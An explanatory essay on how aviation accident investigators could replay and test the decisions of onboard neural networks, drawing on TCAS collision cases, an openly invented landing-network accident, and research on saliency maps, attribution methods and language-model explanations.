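The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) calculates the time until another aircraft is closest and compares it with programmed thresholds, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. It first warns the crew about the traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, which it coordinates with the other aircraft's system.

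On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The two aircraft's collision avoidance systems had issued correctly paired advisories 36 seconds earlier, "climb" for the Tupolev and "descend" for the Boeing. But the air traffic controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they did. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended.

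To rebuild the inputs, investigators at the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, used the altitudes that the Tupolev's transponder had sent and a measurement by a ground station in Austria 25 minutes before the collision. The Tupolev's flight data recorder took its altitude from a separate sensor in steps of about 200 feet, which the investigators considered too coarse. Impact and fire had destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the Tupolev's computer had stored some of the Boeing's data, including its advisory.

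EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, then ran three simulations of the encounter, using three data sources and two analysis tools. The BFU concluded from them that the alerts on both aircraft had matched the design of the logic, and that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. EUROCONTROL also tested CP 112, a modification that existed before the accident. The modified logic would have reversed the advisories partway through, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the reversal.

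The unchanged run therefore ruled out a malfunction in the alerting logic, and the other runs tested a change in the crews' behaviour and a change in the software. Peter Ladkin, who developed Why-Because Analysis, objected in a letter to FlightGlobal that a system can follow its design and still be badly designed. He found it hard to imagine a better situation for a reversal, yet the BFU had reported that the technical conditions for one were not met. The designers later changed the logic. FlightGlobal reported that TCAS version 7.1 includes a form of the modification and that researchers found eight other European encounters of the same kind within five years.

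When a re-run matches the recorded decision, investigators learn less about the design of a neural network than about the design of TCAS. Engineers wrote down the conditions under which TCAS should reverse an advisory, so a critic can read them and disagree. The landing network has to meet an error rate, but it has no written conditions of this kind.

EUROCONTROL also built a replay tool for investigators. According to SKYbrary's *InCAS* (2025), it reads radar data, lets the user remove anomalies, calculates each aircraft's position every second and feeds the result into a full copy of the TCAS logic. The user can choose from three versions of that logic. Investigators have to be careful when they remove anomalies, because a strange value may be a radar error or may reflect something the aircraft's own system also received.

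EUROCONTROL stopped maintaining InCAS in January 2020 and replaced it with CAVEAT. According to SKYbrary's *CAVEAT tool*, investigators can use CAVEAT to explore what-if scenarios, such as how an encounter would have developed if one aircraft had carried no collision-avoidance system. CAVEAT can also vary sensor errors and pilots' responses at random over many runs, since a small difference in either can change the outcome.

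### What the Washington simulations added

The most detailed recent example concerns the collision between a US Army helicopter and a regional jet near Washington's Reagan airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. The jet's crew received a traffic warning 19 seconds before impact but no resolution advisory. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reported to the board that TCAS had worked as designed, because it withholds resolution advisories from a descending aircraft below 900 feet.

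For the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), MIT Lincoln Laboratory then simulated the encounter with different equipment and settings. The simulations included ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, in one version for airliners (Xa) and an unfinished one for helicopters (Xr):

| Change to the encounter | Reduction in the risk of a near collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS gives resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
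| The jet carries ACAS Xa, which gives them down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| The helicopter carries ACAS Xr, with no change to the jet | More than 50% |

The laboratory ran each condition at least 100 times with different position errors. Some of its data came from radar that updated only every 4.7 seconds, so the NTSB also supplied its best estimate of both aircraft's positions at one-second intervals. The simulated pilots ignored traffic warnings and obeyed each first resolution advisory after five seconds. The simulation did not include the size of the aircraft, so the laboratory counted near collisions, in which the aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It estimates that about one in ten near collisions would be an actual collision.

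These percentages therefore depend on pilots responding promptly and correctly. They also leave out nuisance alerts. Designers set the altitude limits to avoid these alerts during ordinary approaches, and replaying one accident does not show how many more a lower limit would cause.

The jet carried TCAS version 7.0, but the simulation with the helicopter's new equipment used version 7.1 for the jet. The NTSB could explain that the differences were irrelevant to this encounter because engineers know what changed between versions. Retraining the landing network could change every weight, so nobody could say the same of two releases without running both.

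### The landing with glare removed and markings restored

The camera frames from the invented landing reveal two things that the other data did not. The sun was low ahead of the aircraft and threw a streak of glare across the runway. The centreline paint had also worn away near the threshold, while the edge line on the right was fresh. An engineer edits the 600 frames from the last 30 seconds in several ways and runs the network on each set. All the numbers are invented:

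| Frames | Average error | Frames more than 3 m wrong | Which causal link the run supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.0 m | 600 | These images led this network to the wrong position |
| Glare removed | 11.6 m | 596 | None, since the error remains |
| Centreline restored | 0.7 m | 11 | The worn paint led to the wrong position |
| Right edge line erased | 1.1 m | 19 | The edge line led to the wrong position |
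| Patch of grass repainted | 11.9 m | 600 | None, but it shows that editing alone does not remove the error |

Restoring the centreline or erasing the edge line almost removes the error, so both the worn paint and the edge line pass the counterfactual test. The most likely explanation is that the network mistook the edge line for the centreline because it could not detect the real one. The investigators could recommend that the airport repaint its runway markings and that the developer train the network on images with worn markings.

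The glare alone was not enough to hide the centreline, because the network detected it correctly when the paint was restored and the glare remained. Removing the glare made little difference, but that result alone could not rule it out, since glare and worn paint might each have been enough to hide the centreline, like the two iced sensors. None of the runs shows why the network was vulnerable to worn paint, which depends on its training.

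### Why an edited image can mislead

An edited frame may look unlike anything in the training data. For example, a digitally painted centreline can have sharper edges than real paint, and the network may respond to the sharpness. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, note that it is hard to tell whether an effect comes from the intended change or from others that came with it. They add that testing every possible change would be impractical.

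Investigators can check for this by running the edited frames through the system's input monitor, making the same change with two different editing methods, or reversing the experiment by erasing the centreline from frames of an ordinary approach to see whether a 12-metre error appears. The best evidence would come from flying a test aircraft on the same approach at dusk before and after the airport repaints the runway. This would produce real images of both conditions, although the light would never be exactly the same.

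A second difficulty is that many unrelated changes may each correct the output. Suppose the engineer makes 1,000 small random changes to the frames, such as slightly brightening them or shifting them by one pixel. If three of these correct the error, the network's answer was stable and the effect of the centreline is informative. If 600 do, the network was close to switching between two answers. The worn paint would still pass the counterfactual test, but so would slightly brighter evening light, and the more useful finding would be that the network was too sensitive to small changes.

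An engineer who expects worn paint to be the cause may stop after the first edit that confirms it. Investigators can guard against this by listing the edits before anyone sees a result and publishing the results of all of them, including those that had no effect.

### Whether the aircraft would have landed safely

A corrected output on the recorded frames does not prove that the landing would have been safe. The camera recorded those frames as the aircraft drifted to the right. If the network had given the correct position from the start, the aircraft would have stayed near the centreline and the camera would have recorded different images. To test whether the landing would have been safe, investigators need a closed-loop simulation, in which the network reads an image, the autopilot responds, the simulated aircraft moves, and the simulator draws the next image from the new position.

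A simplified version shows what the loop adds. Let *y* be the aircraft's distance to the right of the centreline and *e* the network's error, so the network reports that the aircraft is *e* − *y* metres to the left. Suppose the autopilot moves the aircraft to the right at a speed of 0.2 × (*e* − *y*) metres per second. Starting from the centreline, the position after *t* seconds is

*y* = *e* × (1 − exp(−0.2*t*))

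where exp is the exponential function. With an error of 12 metres, the aircraft is 11.97 metres to the right after 30 seconds, close to where it touched down. With the 0.7-metre error that remains after restoring the centreline, it is 0.7 metres to the right.

Counting corrected frames can mislead investigators. Suppose the restored centreline had corrected the output only in the last five seconds, when the aircraft was close enough for the network to detect the paint. The edit would have fixed only 100 of the 600 frames, but the aircraft would probably have stayed on the runway. In the simulation, it is 11.9 metres right of the centreline when the correction begins and 4.4 metres right at touchdown, though it is still moving left at almost 0.9 metres per second.

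A real simulation also has to include the aircraft's inertia, the wind and the crew's reactions. It should first reproduce the accident. If the network does not output about 12 metres on the simulated runway, or the simulated aircraft does not follow the recorded track, investigators have no reason to trust the simulation's predictions for a repainted runway. The Washington simulations did not need to draw images, because collision-avoidance systems work from distances, directions and altitudes.

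### Getting access to the network

Investigators cannot replay a decision without the network's weights, which usually belong to the developer, and the software that runs them. The developer may be a supplier rather than the aircraft's manufacturer, and it may be sold, as Daedalean was in 2025. Investigators also need the training data to check whether the accident frames were unusual for the network, or to train comparison networks. That data may include images that the developer licensed from others.

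Annex 13 gives the investigator in charge unhampered access to the wreckage and all relevant material. Participating countries act through an accredited representative, as EASA explains, and the manufacturer's engineers usually attend as that representative's advisers. Getting material from a supplier in another country is harder, because its government must provide relevant information on request but only what is available to it, which may not include a private company's model weights.

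The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) is more direct. Article 11 gives the investigator in charge free access to relevant information and records held by the manufacturer and the holder of the design approval. The regulation doesn't mention weights or training data, but "relevant information" should cover both. Article 13 requires every "person involved", including anyone who helped design or manufacture the aircraft, to preserve documents, material and recordings after an accident. A developer that routinely deletes old training data would then have to stop, but the data it had already deleted would be lost.

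EASA can help investigators under the same regulation. Its representative may attend tests and simulations, except when investigators are determining causes or drafting recommendations, and may attend read-outs of recordings other than "cockpit voice or image recorders". Legislators probably meant cockpit cameras, but a manufacturer or a pilots' union might argue that a recorder that stores landing frames is an image recorder too. EASA has relevant experience, having included a visual landing guidance system, developed with Daedalean, among the use cases in Issue 02. But it may also have approved the system under investigation, and the regulation allows it to take part only if it has no conflict of interest.

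Under its party system, the NTSB in the United States invites organisations to join an investigation if their staff, activities or products were involved in the accident and they can provide technical experts. The FAA takes part by right. The parties help establish the facts in working groups led by NTSB investigators, and they may propose findings, but the NTSB writes the analysis and determines the probable cause itself. It can also issue subpoenas, so a developer that declined to join could still have to hand over its network.

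### Investigators' staff and computers

Access to the network helps only if somebody at the agency can use it. In a plan for its own use of AI, the NTSB (2025) lists limited specialised AI talent and computing requirements among its obstacles. Replaying a network would call for many of the same skills and machines. The NTSB expects to fill gaps through training, hiring and partnerships with universities or federally funded research centres. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is one of those centres, so the Washington investigation offers a model for such a partnership.

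The European Union requires its member states to give investigation authorities sufficient resources, including qualified staff. Authorities can also ask each other for help, which should be free as far as possible. The network of European authorities is supposed to list the investigators and equipment that each country could lend. A few specialists in neural networks could therefore serve all the authorities, which would be more realistic than expecting each country to hire its own.

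The aircraft's own computer could replay the last three minutes of the approach in three minutes. Running 1,000 edited versions of the 600 frames means processing 600,000 images, which takes a little over eight hours at 20 frames a second. Training the twenty comparison networks that investigators would need to test the training data takes far more computing power, and the developer may be the only organisation with the software and data to do it.

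### Depending on the manufacturer

The manufacturer's stake in the findings, including possible lawsuits over the accident, could affect which tests it runs. Its engineers might favour edits that point to worn paint, which is the airport's responsibility, over edits that reveal a gap in the training data. They could do this in good faith, by first testing the explanation they already believe.

Investigators already accept this kind of dependence. After the Überlingen collision, they took the Tupolev's TCAS computer to its manufacturer, ACSS, which read out the memory while members of the BFU team watched. ACSS also worked out from the raw data when the system had issued its "increase climb" advisory. The BFU could compare the memory with the cockpit recordings and the ground radar, so it did not depend on the manufacturer alone.

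Reading a memory chip leaves less room for judgement than replaying a network, however, because the manufacturer doesn't have to choose which images to edit or how. Investigators could also check TCAS another way, because an industry standard sets out its logic and EUROCONTROL could run its own copy. EUROCONTROL was not fully independent either, since it had helped to develop the system and introduce it in Europe. For a private network, there may be no independent copy.

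Supervision of a replay has to cover the choice of tests as well as the handling of the evidence. Investigators could choose the frames themselves, mix in frames from ordinary approaches without telling the manufacturer which are which, and run the software on their own computer. A second laboratory could repeat some of the runs. Aviation authorities could also keep a sealed copy of each approved version, so that investigators could replay an accident without asking the developer for the software, even if the developer had gone out of business.

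These measures would make replay about as trustworthy as a supervised read-out. Training comparison networks is harder to supervise, because it can take weeks and involves many choices about data and settings. To follow those choices, investigators would need their own expert or an outside laboratory with access to the developer's data.

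## Whether attribution methods can show a cause

Replay tests only the factors that somebody thinks to edit. The engineer who restored the centreline in the accident frames already suspected the worn paint. An attribution method scores every pixel for its share in the 12-metre output, so high scores along the right edge line could point investigators to it even if nobody had suspected it. A manufacturer may well offer such scores as evidence, because EASA includes saliency maps and local approximation among its examples of explanation methods. Investigators would then have to decide whether a high score can support a finding that the edge line led to the wrong position.

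### What the methods calculate

The simplest score is the gradient. Write *F*(*x*) for the network's output on an image *x*, which is a list of 6,220,800 brightness values. The score of value *i* is

∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ

which is the rate at which the output changes when that value alone changes slightly. If raising one value by 0.01 moves the estimated position by 0.0002 metres, its gradient is 0.02. A computer can work out all the gradients in one backward pass through the network, much as the training program does when it adjusts the weights. A gradient saliency map shows the size of each gradient as a bright or dark spot.

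The gradient describes only tiny changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with the function

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At *x* = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0. Yet the input clearly mattered, because with *x* = 0 the output would have been 0.

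Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the real input with a baseline *x*′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

score of *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

For *f* at *x* = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1. With a baseline of 1, the gradient is 0 along the whole path, so the score is 0. Both scores are correct, but each is relative to its own baseline. The scores of all inputs add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

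Shapley values come from the economics of sharing costs and profits. If the inputs switch from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, each switch changes the output by some amount. An input's Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order of switching. SHAP, a widely used method, approximates these values, usually by filling in the missing inputs from training data. For the landing network, a single order takes 6,220,800 runs, or 3.6 days at 20 frames a second, so in practice software groups pixels into patches.

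LIME fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour near one image. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, describe how it works for pictures. The software divides the image into patches, greys out random selections of them, runs the network on each altered copy, and looks for the coefficients that best fit

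*F* ≈ *c*₀ + *c*₁*z*₁ + *c*₂*z*₂ + … + *c*ₘ*z*ₘ

where *z*ⱼ is 1 if patch *j* is visible and 0 if it is grey. Copies that resemble the original count for more, and a penalty keeps the number of patches in the formula small. The coefficients serve as scores.

### The two iced sensors

These methods give a clear answer for the flight-control computer that pushes the nose down if either of two sensors warns of a stall. Its rule was *C* = max(*A*, *B*), and ice made both sensors send false warnings. Whichever warning comes first changes *C* from 0 to 1, and the other then changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each warning has a Shapley value of ½. LIME also gives each warning a coefficient of 0.5 if it gives equal weight to the four possible combinations, since the best-fitting linear formula is 0.25 + 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*.

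This is an improvement on the simple counterfactual test, which names neither sensor. But a different computer might push the nose down only if both sensors give a warning, so that *C* = min(*A*, *B*), and its scores would be the same:

| Method | Either warning is enough | Both warnings are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one warning at a time | 0 each | 1 each |
| Shapley values | ½ each | ½ each |
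| LIME, with equal weights | ½ each | ½ each |

Repairing one sensor would have prevented the dive if both warnings were necessary, but not if either was enough. An investigator with only the Shapley values could not tell which recommendation to make, but removing the warnings one at a time would distinguish the two designs.

LIME's scores also depend on how its user defines "near". If the user excludes the combination with both warnings off because it is furthest from what happened, the formula for the first design becomes *C* = 1 and both coefficients drop to 0.

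The methods can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baselines to the actual values. Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

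### From a score to a finding

To use a saliency map as evidence that the edge line contributed to the landing accident, investigators have to accept three premises:

1. The scores reflect what the network really calculated.
2. An input with a high score influenced the output.
3. That influence contributed to the accident.

### Whether the scores reflect the network

Integrated gradients and SHAP follow an axiom called implementation invariance, under which two networks that give the same output for every possible image must also get the same scores, even if their weights differ. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that such scores must ignore every detail of how engineers built the network. This is acceptable for a finding about the edge line, which concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, but it means the scores cannot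 show how the network combined the cues internally.

Some attribution methods produce maps that barely depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but could only guess on new ones, so a useful method should have produced very different maps for them than for networks trained on the correct labels.

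Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last image-processing layer, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients to produce cleaner pictures, failed, as did a variant that combines it with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

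Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised the top layers of the network, the ranking of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. Yet in one test image, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks. This happens because the method multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so shapes in the photograph appear in the map. Fresh white paint on a dark runway differs strongly from a black baseline, so an integrated-gradients map of the accident frame could show a bright edge line even if the gradients were close to noise.

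Other researchers have qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the check in which each image contained two objects and only one determined the answer. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified as they pass back through the network responded to random weights, and that the result also depended on how the researchers drew the random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the checks to networks that locate objects in images, as Daedalean's traffic-detection system does.

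The 2018 failures therefore concern particular methods on the image classifiers of that time, but the checks are still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a newer type of image network and reported low similarity between maps before and after the weights were changed, though one of its two measures gave a higher similarity than the other. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That goes too far, because passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that the highlighted region determined the output.

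Investigators should still run the randomization test, because it needs only the network and the recorded frames. If the attribution map highlights the edge line just as strongly when the network's weights are random, they can discard the map.

### Whether a high score means influence

Suppose the landing network's error depended on a single number *b*, the brightness of the right edge line, from 0 for black to 10 for fresh white paint. On the evening of the accident *b* was 6. With only one input, completeness fixes the score at the output for *b* = 6 minus the output for the black baseline. Three imaginary networks show how little this reveals:

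| Error in metres | Score of the edge line | Error if the paint were slightly duller (*b* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The distance between *b* and 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2 |
| Always 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 |
| max(0, *b* − 3) | 3 − 0 = 3 | 2 |

The first two networks have the same score, but duller paint would have reduced the error in only one of them. The first and third behave identically at every brightness of 3 or more, yet one has a score of 0 and the other 3. The score depends on how the network treats a completely black line, which the aircraft may never have encountered.

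Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and also linear, meaning that if the output is a plain sum of separate effects, each input's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose a user wants to know from the score whether the network behaves in one way near a particular image or in some other way. Let the sensitivity and specificity be the user's lowest chances of being right about networks of each kind. The theorem states that

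specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is what a user could achieve by tossing a coin. The proof constructs two networks that differ in exactly the behaviour in question but have the same score.

The theorem does not apply to simple models such as weighted sums, for which the methods work well. It also concerns the worst case among all the networks that a given design could represent, and a trained network may be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks too. They trained ten networks on each of five sets of tabular data and three sets of small images, and checked the scores for 20 examples per network. The tests measured how well the scores could be used to tell whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the input at all. The researchers found the right answers by changing the input and running the network again.

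SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests scored individual pixels, whereas an investigator would ask about a whole line of paint. The experiments therefore do not show how well the methods would work on the landing frames. The theorem, however, also holds for groups of inputs.

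*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a second impossibility result, for much simpler functions. It shows that scores for separate inputs cannot represent these functions if even one group of inputs is correlated, but that scores for whole groups can. The pixels of a painted line are strongly correlated, so investigators should at least ask for a score for the whole line.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured result. The theorem undermines that conclusion. An investigator could make the same mistake by ruling out the worn centreline as a cause because its pixels had low scores.

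Integrated gradients would probably give low scores to the area where the centreline paint has worn away, even though the replay showed that the missing paint was half of the explanation. The camera records dark tarmac there at dusk, and those pixel values are close to the black baseline, so the formula multiplies their gradients by almost nothing. Using the frame with the restored centreline as the baseline solves this, because only the repainted pixels differ and their scores must add up to the change in output, which averaged 11.3 metres. But investigators can get the same figure by running the network on both frames and subtracting one output from the other.

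### False alarms and disagreement

Scores can also point to something the network ignored. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted false clues in training images. They pasted a hospital tag onto X-rays of children below the age of puberty, so that a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. Other clues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They then compared networks that relied on the clue with networks that did not.

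With dog photographs, maps from networks that relied on the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88 for similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag, depending on the method. Maps from networks that did not rely on the tag scored 0.73 to 0.81, so the maps could hardly be used to tell the two kinds of network apart. None of the methods reliably showed that a network depended on the blurred background. Fading light is more like the blur than the tag, because it affects the whole image instead of one place.

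The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a network for use. Those who saw saliency maps gave the flawed network a median rating of 3, whether or not they knew about the possible false clues. People rejected it, with a median rating of 2, only when they knew about those clues and saw scores for named concepts such as "tag" instead of for pixels.

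*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies to this work with a way to compare all types of explanation on the same scale when the false clue is unknown, and concludes that some types may detect the clue. An investigator would still need to know which method works for the network in question.

Disagreement between methods makes that choice harder. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they met conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that data scientists have little evidence for choosing between such explanations, and proposes training networks so that the methods agree more. This would give investigators fewer conflicting explanations but not more accurate ones, because two methods that agree can both be wrong.

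Someone with a stake in the result could also exploit the choice of method or baseline. Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 paper cites attacks by two other teams that manipulated saliency maps. With the imaginary edge-line networks, a developer could change how a network responds to a black image, and so change the scores, without affecting how it behaves in flight. A manufacturer would have to plan that before the accident. Choosing a favourable method or baseline afterwards is much easier, and the engineer doing so might not notice the bias. Investigators should choose the method and baseline before anyone sees a map, as they would choose the edits for a replay.

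### Whether the influence mattered to the accident

Suppose a score does measure influence, and a patch of grass contributed 1 metre of the 12. Without the grass, the aircraft would have been about 11 metres from the centreline and its outer wheels would still have left the runway, so the grass influenced the network but made no difference to the accident. If the edge line contributed 9 metres, removing it would probably have kept the aircraft on the runway. Investigators need the closed-loop simulation to confirm this, because a score for one frame does not include the autopilot's response.

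Scores also explain the network's output rather than its error. If the aircraft had been 5 metres right of the centreline when the network reported 17, the scores would have divided up all 17 metres, including the 5 that were correct. Investigators want to know why the network reported 17 instead of 5.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar distinguish between asking "Why P?", where P is the network's output, and asking "Why P, rather than Q?" They classify most saliency maps as answers to the first question, and say that such maps show correlations, not causes. In their example, a network recognises a spoonbill and the map highlights its round pink body, although flamingos have the same body and colour. The answer to "Why a spoonbill, rather than a flamingo?" is the neck, which is S-shaped in a flamingo. Accident investigators nearly always need an answer to the second type of question. But AlRegib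 and Prabhushankar answer it using the network's gradients, without altering the image, and do not present the result as causal.

### Using scores to choose what to alter

The strongest argument for attribution methods is that they save time in the search for a cause. Suppose investigators divide each accident frame into 64 patches. Removing patches one at a time could miss the cause if two cues are each enough to produce the error, so investigators would want to remove them in combinations. There are 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three. Testing every group of three on the 600 frames from the last 30 seconds would take about two weeks if the model processes 20 frames a second. If attribution scores narrowed the list to five patches, testing all 31 combinations of those would take about 16 minutes.

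A wrong score does little harm in this role, since the replay would show that removing the patch had no effect. Missing a factor is more serious, and pixel scores could easily miss the worn centreline. Investigators should therefore add other factors they suspect, such as the paint, the light and the runway's width, to those the scores suggest.

Developers already use attribution this way. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a helicopter whose rotor sits on a triangular mast, which looks rather like a cone. They also cite a small classifier that told dogs from wolves by the snow in the background, as a saliency map revealed. In both cases, the explanation suggests an obvious test, such as removing the snow. They warn, however, that using these methods without precise requirements can create false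 confidence.

Some attribution methods already alter the image. The simplest, occlusion, slides a plain rectangle across the image and records how much the output changes at each position. Others search for the blur or mask that changes the output most. Bilodeau and colleagues report that such methods often work better than SHAP and integrated gradients, though nobody has proved when they are reliable. These methods have the same weaknesses as edited replay frames.

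Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering simple questions by running the network repeatedly. In their example, the input has ten pixels and the network's output cannot change faster than a known rate. To find out whether changing the pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, a tester tries random changes until one does or the runs are used up. About 20,000 runs detect the dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The landing computer could do these runs for one frame in under 17 minutes. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so investigators would have to treat a feature such as the edge line as a single unit.

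### Altering the network's activations

Investigators can also intervene inside the network, which tests its calculation more directly than a saliency map does. In activation patching, an engineer runs the network on the frame with the restored centreline and stores every activation. The engineer then runs the accident frame, but replaces the activations of one group of units with the stored ones and lets the remaining layers calculate as usual. Suppose the error falls from 12 metres to 1.5 when the engineer replaces 40 units in the ninth layer, but falls only to 11.8 when the engineer replaces 40 others in the same layer. The information about the centreline then reaches the output largely through the first 40.

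The developer could search recordings from other flights for frames in which those 40 units behaved as they did in the accident. The search could show which other runways are at risk, including some that look quite different to a person.

Patching one group of units changes nothing if another group also carries enough information to produce the error, as with the iced sensors. Mixing activations from two frames may create a combination that no real image produces. Patching also does not show what the units represent. Labelling them "centreline detectors" is a further claim, which needs its own test on many images.

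Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, starts from a named concept instead, such as worn paint. It takes images that show the concept and images that don't, and finds the direction in the network's activations that best separates them. It then measures how often a small step in that direction would raise a particular output. TCAV helped informed participants reject the flawed network in the 2022 experiment, and it raised fewer false alarms than saliency maps. But it failed to detect the blurred background, and it can test only concepts that somebody has already named.

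Researchers cannot yet fully explain a network from its internal workings. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey explained that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which studies large language models, has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. A landing network is much smaller than a language model, and investigators don't need a complete account to establish one link in an accident. But they should not expect a manufacturer to be able to list every cue its network uses.

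### Tracing an error to the training images

A finding that the developer had too few images of narrow runways at dusk concerns the training, so scores for pixels cannot support it. Influence functions score training images instead. Let *L*(*z*) be the network's error on a training image *z*, and *L*(*a*) its error on the accident frame. The influence of *z* on *a* is

−∇*L*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

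where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights and *H* is a table of second derivatives that describes how the total training error curves around the final weights. The result estimates how quickly the error on the accident frame would change if *z* counted for slightly more in training. A negative number means that *z* was helping.

This method avoids training a new network for every image. But for a network with a million weights, *H* has a trillion entries, so software has to approximate it. A related method does not need *H*. It compares the gradients of the two images in copies of the network saved during training, so investigators could use it only if the developer had kept those copies.

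Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study tested influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. When the researchers applied them to an image containing the planted clue, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it, but the researchers had to know which image to choose. In the user study, people who saw the rankings gave both sound and flawed networks a median rating of 3.

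Missing data is another problem, because a ranking can include only images in the training data. If the developer had no images of narrow runways at dusk, the list for the accident frame might consist of wide runways in daylight. The list would suggest a gap, as would a simple search for the training images most similar to the accident frame, but it would not show that filling the gap would have prevented the error.

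The formula also works when *z* comes from outside the original training set. Investigators could insert a dusk image from a test flight and estimate whether training on it would have reduced the error. The estimate is valid only for small changes, though, and a developer would probably add thousands of such images. Influence functions could help choose which images to add, but proving that they reduce the error would require training comparison networks with and without them.

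### Explanations written by language models

Investigators may prefer a plain-language paragraph to a table of scores. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FlightLLM, a system that writes such paragraphs about hard landings. FlightLLM explains how pilots handled an aircraft, but a manufacturer could build a similar system to explain what an onboard landing network did.

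FlightLLM takes flight data from the last 30 seconds before touchdown and turns the numbers into labels such as "Extremely High". It adds a prediction from CatBoost, a conventional statistical model, and the most similar hard and normal landings on file. A language model then decides whether the landing was hard and explains why. The researchers tested the system on 704 Airbus A320 flights, of which 282 had hard landings. The two best versions each classified 81.56% correctly, slightly more than the best earlier method, which classified 80.14% correctly. The more precise of the two missed over a third of the hard landings.

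There is much less evidence for the explanations. Xu and colleagues examined one hard landing that the system had classified correctly. The aircraft had descended from 20 feet to the runway in only 2.25 seconds, and the text suggested that the pilot had raised the nose too late, which was consistent with the recorded curves. The text also said that the pilot might have kept moving the stick to stay on the glide path, but the data cannot confirm the pilot's intentions. Nobody simulated the landing to check whether raising the nose earlier, as the text advised, would have made it softer.

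Three language models all gave most weight to vertical speed, pitch and timing. Xu and colleagues count this agreement as evidence that the reasoning is sound, but the system gave all three models the same measurements and similar instructions, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

The published explanation also omits the CatBoost prediction, which affects the system's decisions. Accuracy fell to 75.18% when the researchers removed that prediction. The explanation discusses only six flight measurements, so a reader would assume that they determined the verdict, when the CatBoost prediction may have been decisive. Stronger language models were available in 2026 and might write better accounts, but they could still leave out what determined the result.

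Investigators can treat a language model's explanation as a list of claims to check. Suppose it wrote that the landing network "mistook the edge line for the centreline because low sun hid the paint". The replay supports the first half, since erasing the edge line almost removed the error. It doesn't support the second half, which sounds just as convincing. Removing the glare made little difference to the error, but restoring the worn paint did.

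## What investigations of automated vehicles have shown

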